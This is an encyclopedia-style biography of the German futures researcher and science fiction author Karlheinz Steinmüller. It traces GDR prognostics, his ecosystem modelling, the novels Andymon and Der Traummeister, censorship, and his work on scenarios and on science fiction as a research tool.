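# Karlheinz Steinmüller: a career from East German physics and philosophy to futures research

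## Physics, philosophy and computer models in East Germany, 1969 to 1982

Karlheinz Steinmüller, born in 1950 in Klingenthal, Saxony, is a German futures researcher and science fiction writer. He trained as a physicist and philosopher in the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the socialist East German state of 1949 to 1990, and turned to futures research after German unification. He is scientific director of Z_punkt, a consultancy in Cologne and Berlin that he co-founded. Deutsche Biographie's index entry *Steinmüller, Karlheinz*, which is independent of his own CVs, also lists his birthplace, year of birth and occupations as writer and physicist.

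Futures studies, or futures research (Zukunftsforschung), is the systematic study of possible, probable and desirable futures. Nováky and Kristóf (2022) use both names broadly, for many kinds of forward-looking analysis, of which forecasting is among the best known. In his German CV, *Biographische Daten und Publikationen*, Steinmüller describes the field more strictly, as a discipline that tries to build images of the future from facts without letting emotion guide them, though he adds that emotion enters every research process.

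### The short life of GDR prognostics

Nobody could make a career of futures research in the GDR of the 1970s, and Steinmüller has since written several accounts of why. One is his chapter "From Anticipations of a Bright Future to Dissolution", in Nováky, Ramba Varga and Kalas Kőszegi's *Futures Studies in the European Ex Socialist Countries* (2001). He returned to the subject in the last part of a four-part history of German futures research for the *Zeitschrift für Zukunftsforschung*, a journal that began in 2012, and in a 2023 paper, "The Rise and Decline of Prognostics". In the 2001 chapter he writes as a historian, drawing on the books and party documents of the time and leaving out his own experience.

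By his account, the trouble started with doctrine. Official propaganda talked constantly about the bright communist future, but if Marx and Engels had already worked out where history was going, there was little left to study and no room for alternative futures. Readers in the 1950s had to make do with translated Soviet books and East German imitations, such as Karl Böhm and Rolf Dörge's *Unsere Welt von morgen* ("Our World of Tomorrow", 1959). These books promised computers, automated factories and space travel, but only if socialism came first.

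Cybernetics loosened this for a few years. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, which *Rainer Thiel und die Kybernetik* (Thiel, 2020) explains with a toilet cistern, where the rising water lifts a float that moves a lever and automatically shuts off the water. East German universities had at first shunned the subject as "bourgeois". Thiel worked with its chief advocate in the GDR, the philosopher Georg Klaus, whose book on cybernetics was published by the ruling party's publishing house in 1961. By 1967 the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, was promising a party congress that if cybernetics raised productivity, the party would work hard at it "until we master it completely".

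Planners presumably hoped that, if an economy is a web of feedback loops, someone with a good model and a computer could steer it and see some way ahead. Thiel remembers economists telling him during a conference break that they could now throw their data into a computer and let it do the work. He also recalls their pencil diagrams, which lacked the plus and minus signs needed to tell whether a loop damps a disturbance or makes it grow.

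Prognostics (Prognostik), the GDR's name for its officially sanctioned study of the future, came out of the same optimism. The 1967 congress at which Ulbricht praised cybernetics also declared prognostics a decisive instrument of leadership. (Thiel gives the correct date; Steinmüller's chapter implies 1968.) The separate name distinguished it from Western futurology, which East German authors continued to attack as a pseudo-science in the service of capitalism.

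In theory, a researcher making a prognosis started from the "objective law" of social development, Marx's account of how productive forces and the mode of production act on each other. The researcher used this law to work out where society and technology were heading, then passed the result to the planners. Their plan would change society, and the next prognosis had to take those changes into account. The entry *Prognose* in the *Kleines politisches Wörterbuch* (1967), a GDR political dictionary, gives prognosis a broad scope that includes science and technology, social classes, national income and investment.

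The planners were occupied with the next four years and had little use for long-range visions. In his chapter for Nováky and colleagues, Steinmüller concludes that tying prognostics to long-term planning neutralised it. The Council of Ministers had an Institute for Prognostics, but only briefly. Several other institutes took up the subject, but they wrote mostly about the philosophy and method of prognosis and seldom about the future itself. This account may be a little harsh, since the State Planning Commission did have a forecasting department. Its head was Klaus Steinitz, who wrote *Plan – Markt – Demokratie* with Walter and worked at the commission from 1966 to 1979, in that post and one other. But the department was part of the planning apparatus, which is roughly the arrangement Steinmüller criticised.

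The subject was popular outside the institutes. In 1970 the youth newspaper *Junge Welt* asked its readers what they would be doing on Thursday, 6 January 2000, and invited the winners to a banquet two days after that date. The banquet did take place, although East Germany had ceased to exist ten years earlier.

Prognostics was over by about 1972, and Steinmüller gives two causes. The first was domestic, as the GDR lacked the industrial capacity to overtake the West in high technology and people wanted a better standard of living. From 1971 Erich Honecker, who replaced Ulbricht, shifted economic policy towards raising it. The second was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the first report to the Club of Rome, an international circle concerned with global problems. *The Limits to Growth* warned that growth on a finite planet could not continue. East German newspapers and academic journals rejected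 it as doomsday thinking that ignored the difference between capitalism and socialism, but it circulated widely, including outside academia. After that, official accounts of the future consisted of little more than calculations. In 1984 the economist Erich Hanke calculated that communism would arrive once every family earned about 5,000 marks a month, between 2020 and 2030.

The field left behind no specialised journal, university course or lasting institute. Honecker's change of course is a more likely explanation than communism in general, because futures research also existed in other communist countries. In Budapest the planning professor Géza Kovács opened a futures research seminar in 1968, under one-party rule, and a whole school of research and teaching grew from it. Poland's academy had a group called Poland 2000. Steinmüller quotes the Soviet forecaster Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, for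 whom dictatorship and forecasting seemed to exclude each other, but these examples, from other chapters of the same book, make that view hard to accept as it stands.

Steinmüller says that West German universities were also slow to accept futures research, and the history of the field's journals supports his account. Seefried, in *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, dates the West German journal *Analysen und Prognosen* to 1968. It closed in 1981, and the next specialised journal in German, the *Zeitschrift für Zukunftsforschung*, appeared three decades later.

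Steinmüller entered university in 1969, when prognostics was at its height. By the time he had his doctorate, prognostics had been gone for four or five years.

### From solid state physics to the machine theory of life

Almost everything here about Steinmüller's education comes from two CVs he has published, one in German and an English *Short CV*. He studied physics from 1969 to 1973 in Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, and in Berlin, and took his diploma in theoretical solid state physics. Theorists in this field try to derive a crystal's measurable properties, such as whether it conducts electricity, from the quantum mechanics of its atoms and electrons. He then studied philosophy at Humboldt University in Berlin, where he wrote a doctoral thesis, *Die Maschinentheorie des Lebens* ("The Machine Theory of Life"), subtitled "Philosophical Problems of Biological Mechanism".

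Biological mechanism is the view that a living thing is a kind of machine, and that the arrangement of its parts and the laws of physics and chemistry explain everything it does, including growing and reproducing. Vitalists think this explanation leaves out a force or principle found only in living matter.

Reductionism, the word Steinmüller uses for the topic in his *Short CV*, is a broader term that covers claims of very different strength. The weakest is only that organisms consist of ordinary matter. A stronger one is that the way to explain an organism is also to take it apart and study the pieces. The strongest is that the laws of biology follow from those of physics and chemistry, so that biology would one day become part of physics. Many biologists accept the first claim and reject the last, and most of the philosophical difficulty is in deciding where to stop. A solid state theorist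 has a natural interest in the question because his daily work is to derive the whole from its parts, which often succeeds for crystals.

The comparison of organisms to machines has a well-known weakness. Unlike a machine, which somebody designs for a purpose and repairs from outside, an organism has no designer, makes its own parts and to some extent repairs itself. The mechanist must explain this without bringing in a designer. Darwin's theory offers one answer, since variation and selection can produce well-fitted arrangements that nobody planned. Cybernetics offers another, because a system with feedback can keep itself stable or move toward a target by purely physical means. Wiener had paired the animal and the machine in the subtitle of his book on cybernetics, and a 1970s thesis on the machine theory of life could hardly avoid him.

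The dispute was already old by then. Towards the end of the nineteenth century, biologists turned away from speculative philosophy of nature and adopted experimental methods and theories from physics and chemistry. The article *Feministische Inspektionen des Lebensbegriffs* traces this shift through universities and research institutes. Schultz (1909) had already used the thesis's title, *Die Maschinentheorie des Lebens*, for a book that librarians file under mechanics and vitalism. Steinmüller's CVs contain no link between the two works.

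In the GDR the subject was also delicate. The official philosophy, dialectical materialism, rejected vital forces. But it also taught as a basic law that quantitative changes turn into qualitative ones, which suggests that life is more than complicated chemistry. Thiel had already asked in his dissertation, published in 1962, what cybernetics meant for that law. An East German philosopher who defended the machine theory without reservation would have been the wrong kind of materialist, while attacking it too warmly risked sounding like vitalism. Steinmüller's position is uncertain, because his CVs give the subject of the thesis but not its conclusion. The word "problems" in the subtitle perhaps points to criticism, but a single word is weak evidence.

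The date of his doctorate is also uncertain. His English CV gives 1976 and his German CV gives 1977. He may have defended the thesis in one year and received the certificate in the next, but this is a guess. The contributors' list in Nováky and colleagues gives him a PhD in theoretical physics. This is almost certainly a mistake, since both CVs describe a philosophical thesis and the English one gives his title as "Dr. phil."

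### Simulating farmland at the Academy of Sciences

From 1977 to 1982 Steinmüller worked at the Zentralinstitut für Kybernetik und Informationsprozesse (ZKI), the cybernetics and information institute of the GDR Academy of Sciences. The institute owed its existence to the enthusiasm of the Ulbricht years. According to Thiel, he and the psychologist Friedhart Klix won over Max Steenbeck, who chaired the state's Research Council, in a three-hour meeting. The mathematicians on the council were in favour and the physicists against. The Academy raised difficulties over rooms, and the founders found two old barracks in Berlin-Adlershof. Thiel calls the ZKI the Academy's most productive institute, but he was one of its founders.

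Political hopes for cybernetics had faded by the time Steinmüller arrived. Klaus even had to apologise and concede that cybernetics could never be a universal theory of society. But cybernetics still had its institute, where it continued as applied mathematics and computing, and Steinmüller's physics diploma and thesis on organisms as machines made him well suited to a job there.

His German CV lists three tasks: mathematical modelling and computer simulation of combined ecological and economic systems, especially agroecosystems; building a simulation system for ecosystems; and studying theoretical questions of population dynamics. The English version adds the "control" of ecosystems, a term from cybernetics. The CVs are the only source for these descriptions and for the dates.

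An agroecosystem is farmland treated as an ecosystem that includes the crop, weeds, insects, soil and farmer. To simulate one, a modeller picks the quantities to follow, such as the mass of the crop or the number of insects per square metre, and writes a rule for how much each one changes in a day, given the others and the weather. The computer applies these rules day by day until harvest. The modeller can then change one thing, such as the date of spraying, and run the season again. The economic half of the model compares the cost of spraying with the value of the grain saved by it.

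Population dynamics, the more theoretical part of the job, asks how the numbers of interacting species rise and fall. The classic starting point is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let N be the number of pests in a field and P the number of predators that eat them:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = eNP − mP

Here r is the rate at which pests multiply if left alone, a is how fast predators catch them, e is how well predators turn what they eat into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. Setting both lines to zero gives the balance point N = m/e and P = r/a. If a farmer sprays a poison that kills both species at an extra rate s, smaller than r, the balance point shifts to N = (m + s)/e and P = (r − s)/a. There are then more pests and fewer predators than before. This effect is hard to see without the algebra, which is a good reason for an agricultural modeller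 to care about theory.

This is textbook material, and the equations Steinmüller used may have looked quite different, but the approach was certainly current around him. *Qualitative Analysis of Nonlinear Systems by the Lotka-Volterra Approach* (Peschel, Mende and Grauer, 1983) summarised results from a method that the Academy's Mathematics and Cybernetics Division had developed and applied jointly with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, one of the few places where scientists from East and West collaborated. Steinmüller was not a co-author.

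Steinmüller's CVs do not name the simulation system that he helped to build. Modellers wanted software that a biologist could use without programming every model from scratch, and the Academy eventually had such a system, SONCHES, which researchers later applied to insects in winter wheat. Wenzel (1987) covered its design in a thesis, *Problemlösungen bei Entwurf und Realisierung eines fachgebietsorientierten Simulationssystems (SONCHES)*, submitted to the Academy five years after Steinmüller had left. Steinmüller may have worked on a forerunner of SONCHES.

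This work was close to futures research in technique. *The Limits to Growth* also used a computer model that joined an economy to its natural surroundings and ran the two forward together, but it covered the whole planet and more than a century. Modelling a wheat field over one summer was far more modest and politically safer. Steinmüller does not count his ZKI years as futures research. His German CV lists them on a page headed "background", while the page headed "futures research" begins in 1991 with his first post in the field. In 1982 he left the institute to write full time.

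## Science fiction: the freelance years from 1982, later editions and awards

Steinmüller had already published a story collection when he left the Academy. *Der letzte Tag auf der Venus* ("The Last Day on Venus") came out in 1979 from Neues Leben, the publishing house of the GDR's youth organisation, and *Science Fiction Books*, a list on the Steinmüllers' website, credits it to him alone. From 1982 he worked as a freelance writer together with Angela Steinmüller, a mathematician born in 1941. She had been a stenographer, a secretary and a manager at the Berlin gas works, according to Fritzsche's *Science Fiction Literature in East Germany* (2006), before she took her degree at Humboldt University in 1975. She then went into data processing, so both authors knew computers from work.

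Making a living from science fiction was less risky in the GDR than it would have been in the West. Hardly any English-language science fiction reached East German readers before the late 1970s, so local authors had little competition, and every title sold out. Fritzsche cites an estimate that some could live for a year on one book. The Steinmüllers' story "Korallen des Alls" ("Corals of Space", 1984) appeared in a series of cheap booklets with a print run of 100,000 copies per issue. They also published the collection *Windschiefe Geraden* ("Skewed Lines", 1984) and the novel *Pulaster* (1986), and Steinmüller lists radio plays and a biography of Charles Darwin among his works. Their reputation rests mainly on their first novel together.

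### *Andymon*: children raised by a ship

In *Andymon* (1982), a huge automatic ship has been travelling for thousands of years towards a planet hundreds of light years from Earth. There are no people on board until about twenty years before arrival, when the ship begins to grow children in groups of eight from its store of human egg cells. The narrator, Beth, is the second child of the first group.

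In *Breaking Open Utopia*, Gelderloos (2015) describes how machines do everything that parents and schools would do. The children develop in incubators until birth, and a robot called Guro teaches them by asking questions. The ship's computer holds a vast library of Earth's science and culture up to 31 December 2000, but the library contains nothing about who built the ship or why. A device called the Totaloscope stimulates the brain directly, so that a child can live through experiences indistinguishable from real ones, such as a war or a birth on Earth.

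This gap frightens the children. They dig and climb in search of a way out of the nature park where they grow up, and wonder whether anything exists outside the hull. One day they trap Guro and take him apart to find his soul, but find only circuits and wires. Beth later decides that the whole ship is an enormous mechanism whose movements the builders fixed at launch, and that they even calculated his longing for freedom. Steinmüller had written his doctoral thesis on whether a living thing is a machine, and here he and his co-author have a child raised by machines worry about the same question.

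The planet is dead when the settlers arrive, so they set about making it habitable. They breed microbes that turn its poisonous atmosphere into breathable air within months, but mutations and weather upset their plans, and Beth admits that they could not control everything. Just before they flood the surface, they find a glittering crystal tree in a cave. It may be alive, and the flood will destroy it. Their probes had missed it because they were searching for Earth-like life. Steinmüller, who wrote these scenes, had spent five years simulating ecosystems, and Beth's remark sounds like a modeller's. Gelderloos also reads it politically, since an ecology that escapes its planners suggests a society that could do the same.

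The settlers also disagree about how to live, even before the first settlement is ready. Beth's side wants to preserve the ship's technology and eventually build another ship. Some of the younger settlers set up their own city, reject the builders' machines and have children naturally. Beth mocks them for playing Robinson Crusoe. Their leader is then accused of erasing the ship's technical records, and turns out to have been spying on his own people. The ship had also been a kind of prison, so the story is not simply a defence of technology. In the end, the settlers let different communities live by different ideals, while some of them build the new ship.

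Beth writes down his story for the child who will be his counterpart on that ship, but decides not to send it because he thinks everyone has to have their own experiences. For Gelderloos, this ending is the core of the book's criticism of the GDR. Officials expected authors to show *Perspektivbewußtsein*, a conviction that socialism was bound to win, which allowed them to judge the present by what they "knew" of the future. GDR prognostics had rested on the same claim to know where history was going. In *Andymon*, not knowing the future is terrifying on the ship, but it turns out to be necessary for freedom.

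The Steinmüllers explained their aims in similar terms in an afterword to the 2004 edition. They had read the classical utopias of Thomas More, Francis Bacon and Tommaso Campanella and found too much order in all of them. In Campanella's city they saw a hint of "democratic centralism", the GDR's principle of rule from the top. They wanted a "dynamic" utopia rather than a "static" one, where unlimited chances for each person would guarantee the development of the whole. An East German censor could hardly have objected to this principle, even if he disliked how they applied it, because it is very close to the *Communist Manifesto*, where the free development of each is the condition for the free development of all.

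One passage does not fit this reading well. Beth says that by giving his successor the same start, he recognises the "necessity and correctness" of his community's development, which sounds like the official view of history. Gelderloos acknowledges the problem but argues that what Beth considers necessary is the freedom to start from scratch. This is plausible, and the withheld manuscript supports it. The comparison with democratic centralism has weaker support, because the authors made it in print 22 years after the novel, long after the state it referred to had ceased to exist.

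### *Der Traummeister*: a city that cannot dream

*Der Traummeister* ("The Dream Master", 1990) takes place some twenty centuries later on another planet, in the desert city of Miscara. Its people cannot dream, so a dream master in a tower traditionally dreamed for them, and his dreams shaped what they wanted. The last one, Nerev, gave up dreaming in the name of reason and progress, and for 25 years the city has been rich, grey and stagnant. A foreign clockmaker named Kilean arrives and resumes the practice. His companion Glauke, the daughter of a wealthy family, narrates the story.

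The city council wants to control Kilean. It issues guidelines telling him to dream tastefully and strengthen love of the home city, ending with a plea for no innovation. Kilean soon dreams the poor into a revolution instead. He sets up a council open to everyone, but people stop coming because they think politics is for experts. So he dreams them into doing the necessary work, and before long he is dreaming every hour and every grain of the harvest. The storehouses are empty, but the citizens see gardens, and Kilean himself sees a dish of millet as a feast. In the end the townspeople destroy the tower, and Glauke has a dream of her own.

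The German names of the three stages are a pun. *Traumeszucht* is the forced growing of dreams, *Traumessucht* is addiction to them, and *Träume sucht* is the search for them. *Zucht* also means discipline, and the authors applied that word to the classical utopias in their afterword to *Andymon*.

Fritzsche reads the novel as both an allegory of the GDR's decline and a general argument about utopias. Nerev's promise of prosperity and Kilean's promise of equality both fail because one person or a small group designs the good society for everybody else. Such a utopia may begin as a revolution, but it becomes static because nobody outside the tower can change it. A dynamic utopia would have to draw on the wishes of all its members. The novel stops before describing one, and Fritzsche thinks it had to, because a utopia stops being dynamic once somebody writes it down.

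She finds many parallels with the last years of East Germany. Kilean's offer to step back and let the people rule resembles Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union. The Grunelien, a hostile neighbouring people, stand for West Germany. Miscara lives by mining "blue metal", the remains of machines that its ancestors brought and nobody understands any more, much as East German factories kept old equipment going with parts from other machines. The mining raises a dust that destroys people's lungs, at a time when environmental damage was still a political taboo. The most striking parallel is that after the revolution citizens come to the council building only to read the files that an informer kept on them, as East Germans did with the secret police's files after 1989. The authors had finished the book in 1988, and it received approval in October 1989, so they wrote the scene before these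 events unless they changed the text before publication.

Some of the allegory is looser. Nerev's Miscara is a merchant city with rich families and a poor working class, yet Fritzsche also sees similarities to Stalin and the early GDR leadership in Nerev. She argues that the authors disguised their criticism of socialism as criticism of capitalism, and meant both. In an interview in 2000, they told her that they also saw West German consumerism as a collective dream made by other people. Such a flexible interpretation is hard to refute. Her general argument about design from above is stronger, because it follows from the plot and doesn't depend on matching characters to real people.

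The book appeared when East Germans had stopped buying East German products, including books, and West Germans had never bought them. Heyne, a large Munich publisher, brought out an edition in 1992, but many copies ended up in the authors' basement. Fritzsche writes that for several years publishers neither considered manuscripts by former East German authors nor reprinted their older titles, which is a slight overstatement because Neues Leben reissued the Venus stories in a revised edition in 1991. Still, the trade that had supported the two authors for nine years was collapsing, which probably made the salaried research post that Steinmüller took in 1991 more attractive to him.

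### Writing under censorship

No book could appear in the GDR without a printing permit from the state's publishing administration, which also allotted the paper and so decided how many copies a publisher could print. Talking about this in public was taboo. Most of what is known about how the system affected the Steinmüllers comes from their own accounts. They called their 2004 afterword to *Andymon* "This sentence saved the book", which implies that a single sentence got the novel approved. In the interview of 2000 they said that parts of *Der Traummeister* drew on actual proceedings of the ruling party and the Writers' Union, to which both authors belonged. They have also written that the youth organisation asked Neues Leben for more "warlike" science fiction in the 1980s. They had first-hand knowledge, but they recorded these recollections after the state had disappeared, when people admired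 writers for having annoyed its censors.

Fritzsche quotes one of the internal reports that publishing houses obtained on manuscripts. In it, the critic Hartmut Mechtel remarks mildly that a volume of the almanac *Lichtjahr*, which included the Steinmüllers' story "Sterntaler", contains a type of fantasy unfamiliar in East Germany. Fritzsche also shows that truly dystopian novels were rare in the bookshops, and that East German authors who wanted to describe a bad society usually placed it under capitalism or after its collapse. Cyberpunk, with its bleak computerised cities, did not appear at all.

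She infers from this pattern that censorship shaped *Der Traummeister*, and she attributes its open ending partly to self-censorship. But she also argues that nobody can write down a dynamic utopia. If she is right, the Steinmüllers would have left the ending open in a free country too.

It is also unclear how far the two authors opposed the system. In 2000 they said that they had not intended to correct the GDR and had been playing with ideas of what might follow its collapse. Fritzsche, however, concludes that anyone who reads them as merely subversive overlooks their "corrective intentions and tacit support for the system". An essay that Steinmüller published in the GDR in 1987 supports her view. In it he contrasted "bourgeois" science fiction, which plays on fear of technology, with the socialist kind, which helps readers think productively about difficult questions. He also called science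 fiction the realism of a scientific age and argued that it accustoms people to rapid change, an interest he carried into a 1995 report on science fiction as a research tool. The essay had to pass the same controls as the novels, so he may have drawn the contrast between bourgeois and socialist science fiction partly because it was expected. What he wrote about realism and rapid change looks more like his own thinking, although the party's theoretical journal had printed something similar in 1981.

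After unification, Steinmüller could write the history of GDR science fiction without a permit. *Das Ende der Utopischen Literatur* (Steinmüller, 1992) is, according to its subtitle, an obituary for the genre. In 1995 he and Angela Steinmüller published a book of studies whose main title means roughly "A Foretaste of the Bright Tomorrow". They revised and greatly expanded it in 2023 as *Vorgriff auf das Lichte Morgen. Essays zur DDR-Science-Fiction*. The genre comprised about 150 novels and more than a thousand stories, and they divide its history by decade. The 1950s produced optimistic novels about factories and inventions, with many imperialist spies. Space travel dominated the 1960s, after Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin's flight. In the 1970s authors became more satirical and began to criticise the socialism around them, and by the 1980s a communist future was almost impossible to imagine.

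This closely matches the rise and fall of prognostics, except that fiction continued after the official study of the future had stopped. In another comparison relevant to Steinmüller's later profession, the authors say that Marxist-Leninist doctrine assumed a communist future but hardly ever described it in detail, and that the early science fiction novels were the exception. The last chapter is titled "January 8, 2000", the date of the *Junge Welt* banquet.

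### Prizes and polls

The Steinmüllers received their first major distinction in 1989, when two fans, Carsten Hohlfeld and Thomas Braunstein, surveyed East German science fiction fans, who chose them as the country's best authors and *Andymon* as its best book. The novel was already popular with fans, and a Berlin fan club had named itself after it in 1986. But sales also suggest a wide readership. Author Wars' *Andymon* records a fourth East German printing in 1989, and the bookseller Schweitzer Online gives a worldwide total of more than 200,000 copies in nine editions and printings.

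The Steinmüllers had won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, a German science fiction prize, four times by 2021. The first award Fritzsche mentions, which she dates to 1992, went to Angela Steinmüller alone for "Der Kerzenmacher" ("The Candle Maker"). She and Karlheinz won together for "Vor der Zeitreise" ("Before the Journey through Time"), as the best German story of 2003, and for "Marslandschaften" ("Martian Landscapes"), as the best of 2020. The remaining award was for "Leichter als Vakuum" ("Lighter than Vacuum"), also the title of a book they wrote with Erik Simon, a former editor at the East German publisher Das Neue Berlin. The prize is named after Kurd Laßwitz, an early German science fiction author whose work, according to the Steinmüllers, the GDR had nearly forgotten.

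They also received the German Fantasy Prize in 2001. According to their page for *Andymon. Eine Weltraum-Utopie. Roman*, in 2019 the website Tor Online included the novel in its list of the 100 best science fiction books of all time. A jury chose the books after a poll of 219 people, and only six were by German authors.

### The collected works

The Berlin publisher Memoranda has published the Steinmüllers' collected science fiction and essays since 2017. Karlheinz Steinmüller lists fifteen volumes up to 2025, three of them with Erik Simon. The Steinmüllers have revised some of the older books. The 2018 edition of *Andymon*, for example, has a cautiously revised text and a new essay on the long-term prospects of humanity, which Steinmüller also lists as a research interest.

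*Computerdämmerung* ("Twilight of the Computers", 2023) collects stories about computers. Its preface, on punched cards and the end of the computer age, connects the stories to how information technology really developed, stage by stage. *Marslandschaften* (2020) deals with more recent technology, and one of its subjects is a digital aura that appears around some people. In another 2019 story by the Steinmüllers, a man's image suddenly acquires such an aura on every digital device, and he tries to find out who is responsible.

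Four of the fifteen volumes contain essays. The latest, *Rückblick auf das Lichte Morgen* ("Looking Back on the Bright Tomorrow", 2025), returns to the GDR. Its chapter on censorship, "Die befohlene Zukunft" ("The Future by Order"), covers a subject the authors had held over from the 2023 volume. Another chapter discusses realism in science fiction and, judging by its title, goes back to Steinmüller's 1987 essay. A further chapter covers the space adventures in *Mosaik*, an East German comic.

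## Research at the Sekretariat für Zukunftsforschung in Gelsenkirchen, 1991 to 2001

In 1991 Steinmüller took a research post at the Sekretariat für Zukunftsforschung (SFZ), a year-old futures research institute in Gelsenkirchen. Its director, Rolf Kreibich, also ran the Institut für Zukunftsstudien und Technologiebewertung (IZT) in Berlin, which had worked on futures studies and technology assessment since 1981. The SFZ received money from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had an interest in the future of places like Gelsenkirchen, which was losing its coal and steel industries.

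West German universities trained almost nobody in futures research, so the SFZ had to recruit from other subjects. Steinmüller was an East German novelist, but he also had a physics diploma, a doctorate in philosophy and five years of experience in computer modelling. His fiction was probably an advantage too. In 1992 he and Klaus Burmeister, with whom he co-founded the consultancy Z_punkt in 1997, edited *Streifzüge ins Übermorgen* ("Forays into the Day after Tomorrow"), a book on science fiction and futures research.

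Steinmüller's projects at the SFZ included work on the methodological foundations of futures research, scenarios for Russia, and studies of the information society. Scenarios were well suited to Russia in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had collapsed, which made Soviet-era trends a poor guide to the country's future.

In 1993 he edited *Wirklichkeitsmaschinen* ("Reality Machines"), a volume on cyberspace and its consequences. The American cyberpunk author William Gibson had coined the word "cyberspace", and in the early 1990s it mainly meant virtual reality, in which a headset shows the wearer a computer-generated scene that changes as the head turns. Steinmüller had been thinking about such machines for at least a decade, and the Totaloscope in *Andymon* is a much more powerful version of one.

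### Science fiction as a research tool

Steinmüller made his main case for science fiction in an SFZ report, *Gestaltbare Zukünfte* ("Futures That Can Be Shaped", 1995). He sorts the genre into types, as any researcher who uses it must do in some form. For a study of the next thirty years, a novel about one new technology in an otherwise familiar city may be very useful, while one about a war between galactic empires offers little.

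One use he proposes is the thought experiment, in which an author changes a single assumption about the world and follows the consequences into family life, work and politics, which engineers' forecasts seldom cover. In *Andymon*, for example, children raised without any adults build a society, an experiment nobody could ethically run. But the novelist decides how the experiment turns out, and a plot needs conflict, so a story cannot establish that a consequence would follow, though it can draw attention to one that nobody had considered.

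Steinmüller also argues that science fiction can serve as an early warning system. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) shows how this could work. Its hero releases a "tapeworm", a program that copies itself through a computer network and cannot be stopped. Researchers at Xerox borrowed the name "worm" for their experimental programs a few years later. In 1988 a worm written by a student disabled thousands of machines on the early internet, the kind of danger Brunner's readers would already have had in mind.

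The problem with using science fiction as an early warning system is the number of false alarms. In Harry Harrison's *Make Room! Make Room!* (1966), New York City has 35 million people in 1999, more than four times its actual population. A warning can help to prevent what it describes, but that defence would excuse any failed warning. Science fiction can suggest what to investigate, but someone still has to do the research.

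Steinmüller reviews forecasts by Arthur C. Clarke and technologies imagined by Stanisław Lem to judge how well science fiction authors anticipate technology. Clarke is a convenient case because he wrote non-fiction about the future as well as novels, and was willing to give dates. In a 1945 technical article, he proposed relaying radio signals around the world through three satellites, each orbiting in step with the Earth's rotation so that it stayed above the same spot. Communications satellites now use this orbit. But Clarke expected crewed stations, and did not foresee the transistor or how long a satellite could run without repairs.

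Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) contains a timetable that runs to 2100. It correctly predicted a Moon landing by about 1970, and its "global library" around 2000 is a fair description of the World Wide Web. It also predicted fusion power by about 1990 and colonies on other planets by 2000, neither of which happened. Clarke did worst where progress depended on a government paying enormous sums for decades. This is perhaps typical of physicists and engineers, who can work out what is possible more easily than what anybody will pay for.

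Lem avoided dating his predictions. In *Summa technologiae* (1964) he described "phantomatics", a technology that would feed artificial signals to a person's senses and adjust them to whatever the person did. He saw that this feedback distinguished it from film, where the viewer's actions change nothing. He then asked how anyone who had been inside such a machine could be sure they had left it. Virtual reality headsets appeared about 25 years later and work on the same principle, but their illusion is still far too weak to leave users unsure whether they have taken the headset off.

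Lem's method looks sounder than Clarke's timetable, and is also harder to prove wrong, because Lem reasoned about what a technology would do to people without predicting when it would arrive.

Steinmüller considers the predictive value of science fiction limited, and the two authors' records support him. Caution is also warranted because writers have published many thousands of stories about the future. Some were bound to resemble later events, and readers remember those. Measuring how well the genre predicts would require counting the misses too and deciding what qualifies as a prediction in a story that its author may have meant as satire.

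Science fiction can also influence technology, because engineers read it. Hermann Oberth, one of the founders of rocketry, read Jules Verne as a boy and worked out that the cannon that fires Verne's travellers to the Moon would kill them, so he turned to rockets. The novel was wrong about the technology but still helped bring about spaceflight. Steinmüller's later chapter in Hauss's *Foresight* (2010) presents science fiction as a source of "Leitbilder", or guiding images, for innovation. This influence is a better reason to study the genre than its forecasting record. If people try to build what they have read about, reading it can help researchers anticipate what they may build.

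Grillmayr, in *Science-Fiction-Futurologien* (2025), still calls the relationship between futures research and science fiction "spannungsreich", full of tension. Futures researchers have reason to keep their distance from science fiction, since critics who doubt that their field is scientific could use a researcher who writes novels as evidence.

### What a futures researcher can know

In 1997 Steinmüller published a more conventional SFZ report, *Grundlagen und Methoden der Zukunftsforschung* ("Foundations and Methods of Futures Research"), on scenarios, Delphi surveys and technology foresight. It covers what researchers can responsibly say about the future and how they should go about it.

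Futures researchers usually start from the premise that the future is open. According to IZT's *Zukunftsforschung* (2022), a working paper from the SFZ's sister institute in Berlin, nobody can fully determine the future, even in principle, but people can shape which of several possible developments comes about. This is why the field uses the plural "futures", which sounds as strange in German as in English.

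Forecasts can fail because people react to them. If a city council reads that the town will lose a fifth of its inhabitants, it may build a university and keep them. Karl Popper also argued that the course of history cannot be predicted because it depends partly on future discoveries, which nobody can know today. He directed this argument at Marxism, among other doctrines. It is a serious objection to GDR prognostics, which started from an "objective law" of history, but a much weaker one to researchers who agree that the future is open.

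Futures researchers still have some knowledge to work with. In 1997 a demographer could already count the Germans who would turn thirty in 2027, and had to estimate only deaths and migration. Researchers can also make conditional statements, as Steinmüller had done with his ecosystem models, about what happens by August if the farmer sprays in May. People's present expectations are also facts that anyone can collect and compare. Scenarios rely mainly on conditional statements, and Delphi surveys on expectations.

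### Building a scenario

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future and how it could come about. Researchers normally write several, because a single one would look like a forecast. The word comes from theatre and film, and Herman Kahn brought it into futures research in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that worked for the air force.

A common German procedure begins with a question about a particular place and date, such as what a former mining town will be like in twenty years. The team lists everything that could influence the answer, picks out the factors that matter most and are least certain, and writes down two or three ways each of them could develop.

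The next step is to find out which developments fit together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the team has chosen three factors for its mining town. New industries arrive or stay away, the population holds steady or shrinks, and the town's budget is balanced or in deficit. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The team decides that people would not leave a town with new jobs, which rules out two of the eight, and that a town without new industries could not balance its budget, which rules out two more. Four are left:

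| New industries | Population | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| arrive | steady | balanced |
| arrive | steady | deficit |
| stay away | steady | deficit |
| stay away | shrinks | deficit |

The team would probably keep the first and last as clear contrasts. The third is the most interesting because it seems implausible at first, but people might stay in a town without jobs if housing is cheap and they can commute to a neighbouring city. The town's planners may never have considered this future, which would require railway lines rather than industrial estates.

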